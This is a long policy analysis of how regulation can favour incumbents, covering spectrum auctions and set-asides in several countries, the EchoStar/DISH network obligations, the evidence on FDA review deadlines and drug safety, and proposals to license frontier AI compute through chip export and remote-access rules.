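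The department had some reason to distrust incumbents' claims of shortage. AT&T had defended its attempt to buy T-Mobile partly by arguing that both companies had few other ways to get more capacity. After they abandoned the merger in 2011, both announced larger network upgrades than they had suggested were possible. These upgrades relied partly on reusing spectrum from older technologies. But the department also acknowledged that, under some conditions, doubling a firm's spectrum more than doubles its capacity. A government that keeps incumbents out of an auction may give up some of that extra capacity.

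AT&T's general counsel accused the Department of Justice of proposing to "rig" the auction, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, concluded that foreclosure value, which is what an incumbent gains by keeping spectrum from rivals, did not justify designing the auction to favour Sprint and T-Mobile. An incumbent might overbid for this reason, but it is hard to prove that one has, because a high bid looks the same whatever its motive.

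As a compromise, the FCC decided in 2014 to reserve part of its next auction of low-frequency spectrum for firms that held little of it. In that auction, which ended in 2017, T-Mobile spent about $8 billion, the satellite television company DISH about $6.2 billion, AT&T less than $1 billion and Verizon nothing. Either AT&T and Verizon, the two market leaders, had never wanted to pay much to exclude rivals, or they saw no point in paying because the reserve made exclusion impossible.

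### Reserved licences in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

In 2000 Britain auctioned five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile service. It already had four mobile operators and reserved the largest licence for a new entrant. Thirteen firms bid, nine of them new, and the sale raised £22.5 billion. A company backed by Hutchison, a Hong Kong group, bought the reserved licence for £4.4 billion and opened its network in 2003 under the name 3. Vodafone paid almost £6 billion for a licence with slightly less spectrum, so the reservation may have saved the entrant about £1.6 billion.

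The Dutch government also offered five licences that summer, but the Netherlands already had five operators. The economist Paul Klemperer, who had advised the British government, thought this design almost certain to fail. Incumbents already had masts, brands and customers, so a licence was worth more to them than to a newcomer, and in an auction with rising bids they could always outbid one. Strong outsiders foresaw this and joined incumbents as partners instead of bidding against them. Only one new firm, Versatel, took part. An incumbent, Telfort, threatened to sue it for damages, alleging that it was bidding only to raise the others' costs or to win access to their networks. Versatel soon dropped out, and all five incumbents got a licence.

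The British auction raised about €650 per inhabitant and the Dutch one €170, by Klemperer's figures. Investors' enthusiasm for telephone companies had begun to fade between the two sales, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because Germany raised €615 per inhabitant a few weeks after the Dutch auction. Winning a licence also did not ensure that a new firm would compete. Two new firms bought licences in Germany, and both gave up without building a lasting network.

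Britain had four incumbents, and when the government expected to offer only four licences, Klemperer and his colleagues proposed an auction as an alternative to reserving one for a newcomer. Bids would rise until five firms remained, and each of the five would then make one sealed offer. An incumbent could not have waited to see a newcomer's bid and then beaten it, and it would have lost if it offered too little, so weaker firms had some reason to take part. The government dropped the plan once it found room for a fifth licence, because a newcomer was then certain to win one.

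In its 2008 auction, Canada reserved 40 of the 90 megahertz (MHz) in the main band for new entrants and barred them from selling those licences to incumbents for five years. Several firms entered. Mobilicity sought protection from its creditors in 2013, and Rogers, one of the three national incumbents, bought it in 2015. Rogers also took over the reserved licences of Shaw, a cable company that had never built a mobile network on them. Telus, another incumbent, bought Public Mobile, which had won unreserved spectrum. Wind Mobile lasted longer. Shaw bought it in 2016 and renamed it Freedom. When Rogers bought Shaw in 2023, it had to allow the sale of Freedom to Videotron, a Quebec cable company that had also bought reserved licences in 2008.

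Videotron became Canada's fourth-largest operator. It already had a cable network, customers and income in Quebec, whereas Wind and Mobilicity had to start from nothing and rely on incumbents' networks wherever they had not yet built their own. The set-aside probably helped entrants most when they already had much of what they needed besides spectrum. Customers seem to have gained too. Canada's Competition Bureau found in 2019 that prices were 35% to 40% lower where firms of this kind had won more than 5.5% of the market, though part of that difference could be due to where those firms chose to compete.

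Britain's entrant, Three, stayed independent for longer than most of the Canadian ones, competing for 22 years before it merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025.

### NextWave and DISH's partners

In the United States, the FCC reserved a block of mobile licences for small firms in 1996, took 25% off their bids and let them pay over ten years. NextWave, a new company, bid $4.7 billion and paid about a tenth of that upfront.

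Those terms rewarded gambling. Imagine a licence that is equally likely to turn out to be worth $160 million or $40 million. A firm that must pay in full breaks even, on average, at a bid of $100 million. A firm that pays 10% now and can abandon the licence if it disappoints loses only its deposit in the bad case. It can bid B and expect to come out ahead as long as

½(160 − B) − ½(0.1B) > 0,

which holds for any bid up to about $145 million. Firms that had every intention of paying would therefore tend to lose to firms that were prepared to default.

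The market value of such licences fell soon after the auction, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and in 2001 resold them for almost $16 billion, mostly to large operators and companies allied with them. But in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not let the FCC cancel a licence just because its holder had failed to pay. NextWave got its licences back and sold most of them to Cingular and Verizon, two of the largest incumbents. Much of the spectrum had gone unused for about eight years.

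Another weakness was that small-business credits depended on a firm's size, so a large company new to mobile service, such as DISH, did not qualify. In an auction that began in 2014, two small companies, Northstar and SNR, bid $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in credits. DISH had supplied most of the money and held an 85% stake in each company. The FCC decided in 2015 that DISH effectively controlled both and refused the credits.

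Northstar and SNR paid full price for most of their licences and gave up the rest, which the FCC did not auction again until June 2026. DISH's partners had won 197 of the 200 licences in the 2026 sale the first time they were auctioned, according to PolicyTracker. This time Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, the three big operators, took 194 of them, and Verizon alone paid 88.5% of the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Accounts for 88 Percent of AWS-3 Auction Spending* (2026). PolicyTracker counts only two small regional winners. Bidding credits came to $541,250 out of $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Public Reporting System*. The FCC had been right to refuse a large company a discount meant for small ones, but eleven years later the licences went almost entirely to incumbents.

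### Caps on holdings

A cap limits how much spectrum one firm may hold in an area, so officials do not have to decide which newcomers deserve help. In 1994 the FCC set a general limit of 45 MHz. The two cellular companies in each market already had 25 MHz each, so neither could buy, in its own area, one of the 30 MHz licences that the FCC auctioned in 1995. Sprint and several newer companies bought many of these licences and built competing networks. The average monthly mobile bill fell by more than a third in the five years to 1998, although digital equipment was also making calls cheaper to carry.

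The FCC raised its cap on spectrum holdings in 2001 and abolished it in 2003. By the end of 2005, mergers had reduced six national operators to four. The FCC now looks more closely at any purchase that would give a firm about a third of the usable spectrum in an area, and it has a similar test for low frequencies. Case-by-case review can help when a larger holding would improve service, but it restores some of the discretion that auctions removed. In 2013 the Department of Justice preferred case-by-case review for mergers, but for auctions it preferred fixed, published limits. An operator's bid on one licence depends partly on which others it can get, so the operator needs to know in advance what it may keep.

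The FCC's present test is loose. In *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), the FCC found that buying licences from EchoStar, DISH's parent company, would put AT&T over the low-frequency threshold in 354 markets with about 65% of the US population. It approved the sale anyway, explaining that the thresholds are "not a hard cap" and that Verizon and T-Mobile also had plenty of spectrum in those markets. One of the bands AT&T was buying had been subject to a real cap of 40 MHz per firm, but that cap expired on 4 January 2026, while the application was pending, and AT&T could then hold up to 100 MHz there.

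### EchoStar and the duty to build

Firms may buy spectrum and leave it idle, either to keep it from rivals or to sell it later. The FCC therefore requires licence holders to cover a certain share of the population by a deadline. The requirement is the same for all of them, but an incumbent can often meet it by adding equipment to its existing masts, while an entrant has to build a whole network.

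DISH became the main test of this policy in 2020, when T-Mobile bought Sprint and left the country with three national mobile networks. The government allowed the merger partly because DISH would buy Sprint's Boost Mobile brand and build a fourth network. The Department of Justice promised in *Court Enters Final Judgment in T-Mobile/Sprint Transaction* that this would bring DISH's "extensive spectrum holdings to the market". DISH had to reach at least 70% of the population in its licensed areas by 14 June 2025, according to TV Tech's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar's 5G, Satellite Spectrum*. In September 2024 FCC staff extended several deadlines, some as far as June 2028, in return for other commitments.

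SpaceX wanted more spectrum for its Starlink satellites and complained that DISH barely used what it had. In May 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, opened a review and accused EchoStar of "negotiating behind closed doors" to win the extension (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights*, 2025). EchoStar said it had met its revised duties. A writer at Notice & Comment objected that Carr had offered no meaningful statistics showing that EchoStar was hoarding spectrum.

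EchoStar stopped making some interest payments and considered bankruptcy. In August 2025 it agreed to sell licences to AT&T for $23 billion, and soon afterwards it agreed to sell others to SpaceX. Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use* reports that Carr then told his staff to find that EchoStar had met its obligations. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) says that Carr "essentially forced" the sales. That may be too strong, but he had threatened to take the licences away and withdrew the threat once EchoStar agreed to sell.

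On 12 May 2026, the FCC approved both sales, with about 50 MHz going to AT&T and 65 MHz to SpaceX (FCC, 2026). AT&T was already using some of the spectrum at 23,000 sites under temporary permission, and the FCC said this had raised download speeds by up to 80%. The public therefore got some benefit from spectrum that EchoStar had left idle. AT&T also received extra time to build on the low-frequency licences, though less than it had asked for. Carr had criticised EchoStar's extension as a staff-level decision, but FCC staff also granted AT&T's, this time after asking for public comment.

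The Rural Wireless Association and the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that the country was losing its chance of a fourth national network. FCC officials answered that EchoStar had never mattered much. Its mobile subscribers had fallen from 9.4 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024, and in May 2025 only 1.3 million used its own network, while the rest relied on AT&T's or T-Mobile's. These figures suggest that EchoStar might have failed even without the FCC's review. But the number of customers on rivals' networks is a poor guide to how strongly EchoStar would have competed once it had finished building its own, which is the competition that the 2020 settlement was meant to create.

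In July 2026 a judge ended DISH's obligation to run a network. The Department of Justice had told him that no available outcome would keep EchoStar operating a network, according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*. By then DISH Wireless, the EchoStar subsidiary that had built the network, was bankrupt. It and its affiliates had spent more than $13 billion on construction, according to a court filing cited by the FCC, and had told thousands of landlords and suppliers that it no longer had to honour their contracts. The FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for those who had built the network, but one tower company claims $3.5 billion. Suppliers may now ask the next entrant for more money in advance.

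DISH had paid roughly $13.5 billion at auction for the spectrum licences that AT&T bought for $23 billion, but the network it had been required to build was nearly worthless. A speculator who had bought the same licences and built as little as possible might have done better.

AT&T gained some low-frequency spectrum of the kind DISH had bought in the 2017 auction, where the FCC had limited what AT&T could buy. The June 2026 auction suggests that taking the licences back and auctioning them again might not have produced a different result. But the licences sold in June 2026 were a patchwork, more useful to firms that already had networks around them, and a nationwide block might have attracted new bidders. The FCC could also have kept incumbents out of the sale.

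SpaceX may yet become the competitor that EchoStar failed to become. In October 2026 it agreed to buy low-frequency licences, reportedly for $8 billion, to improve coverage inside buildings. But *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that SpaceX still needs ground stations and that none of the big three wants to lease it capacity. SpaceX has also discussed buying Boost Mobile, which runs on capacity leased from AT&T and T-Mobile. *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile* (de Looper, 2026) reports that analysts doubt those leases would pass to SpaceX.

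## Do deadlines and published standards speed approval at the cost of safety?

The FCC could prevent interference by limiting every transmitter's power, but no such limit makes an untested drug or heart valve safe, so the FDA has to judge each new product from evidence before doctors can use it. It has done this for decades, and researchers can compare how long its reviews took with how much harm the products did later. Their work suggests that deadlines speed approval when the regulator also gets money for staff, but they still dispute whether regulators approve more unsafe drugs when they rush to meet a deadline. Publishing the criteria in advance also seems to save months. It seems less likely to reduce safety, though the main study of it measured only approval time.

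### First drugs and first devices

The first drug for a disease usually gets through review faster than later ones. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. It used duration analysis, which estimates a drug's chance of approval in each month it remains under review. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to its expected review. Because the measure is logarithmic, coming second instead of first matters as much as coming tenth instead of fifth.

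This fits Carpenter's earlier theory that patients press hardest for a drug when they have no treatment. The researchers also looked for signs of capture, but the pattern depended more on the disease than on the firm.

A firm's scientific reputation may still shorten FDA review. The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes a study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004, in which drugs from the top 15% of firms by scientific standing spent about 200 days less in review than drugs from mid-ranked firms. The study's author thought this had little to do with the quality of the particular drug. If so, the faster review comes close to favouritism, unless respected firms also prepare better applications.

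The first high-risk medical device of a new kind is at a disadvantage because its review takes longer. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared each pioneer with the first follower in the same category, using FDA records from 1977 to 2007. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

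Stern concluded that neither the FDA nor the applicant was sure which tests a device in a new category needed. That uncertainty delayed pioneers more than unfamiliar technology did. The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, its label for a type of device. Those versions met the usual delay for pioneers even though reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

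### New firms and new kinds of product

Delaying new kinds of device differs from delaying new firms. An established manufacturer that opens a new category also has to wait, and a start-up that copies its device benefits from the earlier approval. A rule that slowed every new firm, whatever it sold, would directly favor incumbents.

Average review times can make a delay for pioneering devices look like a delay for new firms. Suppose a pioneering device takes 28 months to review and a follower takes 21, whichever firm makes it. If half of new firms' applications are for pioneering devices but only a tenth of incumbents' are, new firms will wait 24.5 months on average and incumbents 21.7. That gap could look like favouritism, although the regulator has treated every firm alike. Conversely, if new firms mostly copy existing devices, their low average wait could hide a real penalty on them. A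 fair comparison therefore needs new and established firms with the same kind of product.

The pioneer's delay still hurts small firms more, because they have less money to get through the wait. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that financially constrained firms were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. FDAnews reports that small companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices but 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs. Differences in research costs could explain part of that gap, but it is also consistent with small device makers letting others go first, which would leave large firms to decide which new kinds of device reach patients.

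### Published guidance

Stern also looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. In an earlier version of the paper, the reduction ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents.

Some of that saving may come from the FDA's experience rather than from published guidance. The FDA tends to write guidance once it understands a type of device, and by then reviews might have become faster anyway. But the defibrillator example suggests that experience alone does not remove the delay. Guidance should also help newcomers most, because it gives every applicant knowledge that firms with previous approvals may already have from dealing with reviewers.

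Published guidance need not lower the standard of proof, because a company that knows which trial to run still has to run it. However, Stern did not measure whether devices approved under guidance injured more patients. Guidance could also become too closely fitted to the first product, so that a later device with a different and perhaps better design has to pass tests that do not suit it.

The same problem has appeared with medical software in Europe. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements, and finds that lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market.

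### The 1992 user-fee law

Until 1992, the FDA faced no penalty for taking too long to review a new drug. Patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year was a bargain between them, Congress and the agency. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and aim to meet deadlines. It would aim to review a standard drug within twelve months, cut to ten after 1997, and a "priority" drug, which offered a significant improvement over existing treatments, within six.

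The FDA promised to meet these targets for 90% of applications. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law required it to meet them in any particular case. But Congress had to renew the law every five years, and if the FDA kept missing its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They had already been falling, and would have reached 20.4 months if the earlier trend had continued. The law therefore seems to account for about six of the ten months saved, most of it in the first five years.

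A similar bargain for medical devices did much less. According to the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act*, review times for high-risk devices had been falling by 8% a year before the fees began in 2003, and the law did not speed up the decline. Stern's findings suggest this may be because extra reviewers can shorten a queue but help less when nobody has decided what evidence a device needs.

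In 2012 Congress extended fees to generic drugs, whose makers enter the market to compete with the brand-name incumbent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs but Competition Still Lags* (2019) describes how the fees funded reviews and work on a backlog of applications. As the title indicates, more approvals brought less competition than Congress had hoped.

### Approvals just before the deadline

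In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Their data contained errors, which they corrected, and FDA officials disputed the finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues re-examined the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data that covered a longer period.

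The deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals. Among 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, priority drugs submitted before the law had no peak in approvals at six months. Under the law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

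Once a priority drug missed its deadline, its chance of approval fell, and by the eighth month it was one-twelfth of what it had been in the sixth. A late drug no longer counted towards the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry. An absolute deadline can therefore help most applicants but delay a difficult application, perhaps from an unfamiliar firm, even longer.

Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the year, the number of earlier drugs for that disease and the firm's experience.

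| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The standard errors imply very wide ranges. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean about 12% of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn, but the true figure could be from 3% to 39%.

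Rushed review is a plausible cause. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and made them hurry the wording of drug labels, which warn doctors about risks. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. But the researchers could not assign drugs to approval dates at random. A drug with a troublesome side effect might take reviewers until the last month, and might cause harm later even if they had more time. And if a drug was approved long after the deadline, the company may have had to supply more evidence first, which would make the drug safer than one approved on the first attempt.

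Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in the 2012 data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected both, the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had a stake in the dispute, having been among the FDA officials who challenged the 2008 result, but that does not make the corrections wrong. Safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result, and the lack of statistical significance in such a small sample does not rule out a serious effect. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch approvals together, but only weak evidence that the bunching harms patients.

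If the FDA were lenient towards experienced firms, their drugs should have more safety problems after approval. In the 2012 analysis, each earlier approval a firm had won was associated with about 3% higher odds of a later black-box warning, but chance could explain this, and there was no clear link with withdrawals. Another possible explanation is that large firms sell their drugs to more patients, which reveals rare side effects sooner.

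### Total benefit and total harm

Even if some rushed approvals were mistakes, the law may have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life, by blaming the law for every death linked to drugs that companies had submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

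On these figures the gain is at least two and a half times the loss. But the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that injured people and stayed on the market. The estimate of benefit converts economic value into years of life, so it depends on how well prices reflect what a drug does for patients. The gain could exceed the loss even if approvals made in the last two months before a deadline were dangerous. In that case the FDA could keep most of the benefit and reduce the harm by giving difficult applications more time.

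Medical devices provide more direct evidence on whether harm rises when access widens. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers used FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to study what happened when the agency eased its review of particular types of device. More firms entered, and innovation increased most among smaller, less experienced ones. The price of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where makers faced greater legal liability. Rogers suggests that product standards and the threat of lawsuits partly substituted for review before sale.

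The FDA presumably chose types of device it already had reason to think safe, so the result may not apply to new ones. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the stricter American requirements for devices with the looser European ones and found that the extra American testing produced valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to the best available, and Europe would have gained from more testing. The two papers are compatible if regulators learn a lot from tests of a new kind of device but little from tests of an old one.

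Delay also keeps some products from ever reaching the regulator, a harm that injury counts don't include. Where the FDA had taken three months longer to approve drugs for a disease, companies had on average one fewer drug for it in development, although those diseases may also have been harder to treat. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which longer assessment uses up patent life, which weakens the incentive to develop devices. In that model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%.

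### When time runs out

An agency needs enough reviewers to meet a deadline without weakening its reviews. Suppose it receives 120 applications a year, each needs a year of one reviewer's time, and the agency has 100 reviewers. The backlog grows by 20 a year. If Congress imposes a deadline without adding staff, the agency has to cut a sixth of the work from every review, return some applications before finishing their reviews, or miss the deadline. Hiring 20 more reviewers at $250,000 each would cost about $42,000 per application. If the agency charged applicants that amount, the fixed fee would burden small firms most. American law lets the FDA waive its application fee for a small company's first drug.

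A deadline without staff or penalties may achieve little. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which covers rulemaking, distinguishes non-binding time frames, hard deadlines, and deadlines with a statutory penalty. The 90-day target in the Fed's payment account proposal seems closest to a non-binding time frame. People harmed by delay can sue, but only over an action the law requires the agency to take. Even then, the court may only set a new deadline, as one did when the FDA missed its deadlines for new food safety rules. Open Casebook calls that remedy better than nothing but hardly sufficient.

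The effect of a deadline also depends on what the agency has to do by then. The FDA's targets count decisions, not approvals, so reviewers can meet them by returning an application with a request for more evidence. That protects patients but leaves the firm waiting. Total time from first application to approval is therefore a better measure of delay than the share of deadlines met.

Default approval favours the applicant most, because the product may go on sale if the regulator misses its deadline. From 1938 to 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after the company applied, unless the FDA objected or extended the period. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly told it that its evidence was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for more evidence when doctors abroad linked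 the drug to birth defects. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of new drugs without the FDA's explicit approval.

If Kelsey had been busier or less stubborn, the drug could have gone on sale because her time to review it had run out. Default approval may not guarantee speed either, since a worried reviewer can keep restarting the review period, as she did. Default approval carried much less risk for arbitrated interconnection contracts between telephone companies. A bad contract could not cause birth defects, and the state commission had already arbitrated the dispute before the 30-day limit began.

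European regulators grant some drugs conditional approval on early evidence if the company promises to supply more. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that the last of the promised evidence for cancer drugs was typically due almost four years after approval. More than half of the drugs still had only conditional approval when the study ended. Patients got earlier access, but for years neither they nor the regulator had the evidence a full review would have required.

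## Would licensing access to frontier compute entrench the largest AI firms?

A government could require a licence to buy, rent or supply frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips that train and run the most capable AI models. This would let it intervene before a company trains a model, whereas the FDA examines a drug after a company has developed it. The United States already requires a licence for many exports of these chips, but not for chips that American companies use at home. Wider licensing would probably help the largest cloud companies most, because they could absorb the cost and would vet customers who compete with them. A high compute threshold would exempt small AI labs at first, but it would cover smaller and smaller firms as computing got cheaper.

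### Who owns the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but suppliers can withhold chips and officials can count them. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Very few companies make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. IFP, a think tank, projected in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that China's output of AI chips in 2025 would be only 1–4% of American production.

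Ownership is also concentrated. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of computing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, and that the United States hosted about three quarters of the total. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. In mid-2025 Amazon had 30% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. Those shares cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

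No AI lab owns close to a majority of the advanced chips used for AI. In June 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 230,000 advanced Nvidia chips in its Colossus fleet. Based on figures from the think tank IFP, that fleet had about 2.5% of the computing power of all the Hopper and Blackwell chips, Nvidia's two latest generations, that IFP expected to be in use by the end of the year. But a new firm could not afford nearly that many chips.

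The three big cloud companies also compete with some of their customers. Google develops the Gemini models, rents out chips and has invested in Anthropic, a rival lab. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and released its own model, Ergo, in December 2026. Microsoft builds models and has a large stake in OpenAI. Cloud companies also design the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon.

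A cloud company therefore has the conflict of interest that led Britain to separate Openreach from the rest of BT. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported that deals between cloud companies and AI labs could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked, and could make it harder for the labs to change suppliers.

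A lab that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft, Google or a specialist such as CoreWeave, which rents out chips but does not sell a leading model of its own. MCI had no alternative to AT&T's local wires. Compute would become more like those wires if licensing reduced the number of suppliers or made them all apply the same cautious rules.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious plan for compute licences came in the last days of the Biden administration from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) expanded controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models.

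The rule offered large data centre operators two kinds of approval, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). "Universal" approval was for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries. "National" approval was for companies from most other places, but not from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A White House fact sheet gave the main quantities:

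| Buyer | What it could have obtained |
|---|---|
| Operator with universal approval | General permission, with up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country outside the allied group |
| Operator with national approval | Up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years |
| Other buyers outside the allied group | A share of a quota of about 50,000 chips per country |
| Anyone placing a small order | Up to about 1,700 chips without a licence, outside the quota |

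The 7% limit would have let the largest operators put the most chips in one country. A company with 2 million chips could have put 140,000 there, while a company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000. The limit was meant to improve security by keeping most of each operator's chips in trusted countries, but it would have done so by tying a company's growth abroad to its existing size.

The shared quotas could also have let an established operator crowd out its competitors. If it ordered 40,000 of a country's 50,000 chips, its competitors would have had to share the other 10,000. The operator might have ordered more than it needed, much as an incumbent may bid for spectrum to keep a rival out. The exemption for small orders would have helped new firms. At IFP's rental prices for late 2025, 1,700 of Nvidia's H200 chips cost about $42 million a year, more than most start-ups can spend on computing.

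The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule's provisions. The rule therefore shows how officials planned to divide up compute, but not how the quotas would have affected entry or safety.

### Chips for China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased its restrictions on selling the H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. One condition limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. A chip maker that has shipped a million units of a product in the United States can send 500,000 to China, but a newcomer that has shipped 10,000 can send only 5,000.

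According to the rule's summary, the new policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A newcomer that launched an equivalent chip a month later would not qualify. The cut-off looks like protection for incumbents, but its purpose may be different. It stops companies from designing new chips specifically to stay within export limits, as Nvidia did with the H20, a weaker chip made to fit earlier limits.

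An independent laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale has to test a sample of each shipment. The rule does not require the same independence in checking who will use the chips. The data centre that receives them has to screen its own cloud customers. If that data centre belonged to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and runs a cloud business, Alibaba would be screening some of its competitors.

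The bureau estimated, as a law on paperwork requires, that filling in the application form takes 29.7 minutes. That leaves out most of the work and expense of getting a licence. The applicant also has to gather sales records, arrange the laboratory tests and show that the recipient has adequate security. A large exporter probably already has staff who do such work.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid US export controls by renting restricted chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that export controls did not cover cloud computing.

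The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the gap on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there. A data centre that later begins serving such customers also needs a licence. The bureau decides each application case by case.

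The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in American export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule treats data centres that share work as a single system and adds up their TPP. Otherwise an operator could avoid the licence by splitting a large cluster between several buildings.

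The bureau calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 chips. Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA lists speeds of 10,000 trillion calculations a second for the original version and 15,000 trillion for Blackwell Ultra.

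| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Their combined 8-bit speed (quintillion calculations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.5 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 200 | 1.0 |

Blackwell Ultra reaches the threshold with fewer chips than the original Blackwell because it is faster at 4 bits, even though it is no faster at 8 bits. IFP warns that TPP can mislead in this way, since companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train leading models in late 2025. A customer that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore gets a third less computing power below the threshold if its supplier has bought Blackwell Ultra instead of the original.

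The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. At the prices in IFP's report, renting enough chips to reach it would cost about $9 million to $19 million a year, depending on the chip. Running 758 H200s for a year at 40% of their top speed would produce about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, about 67 times the threshold.

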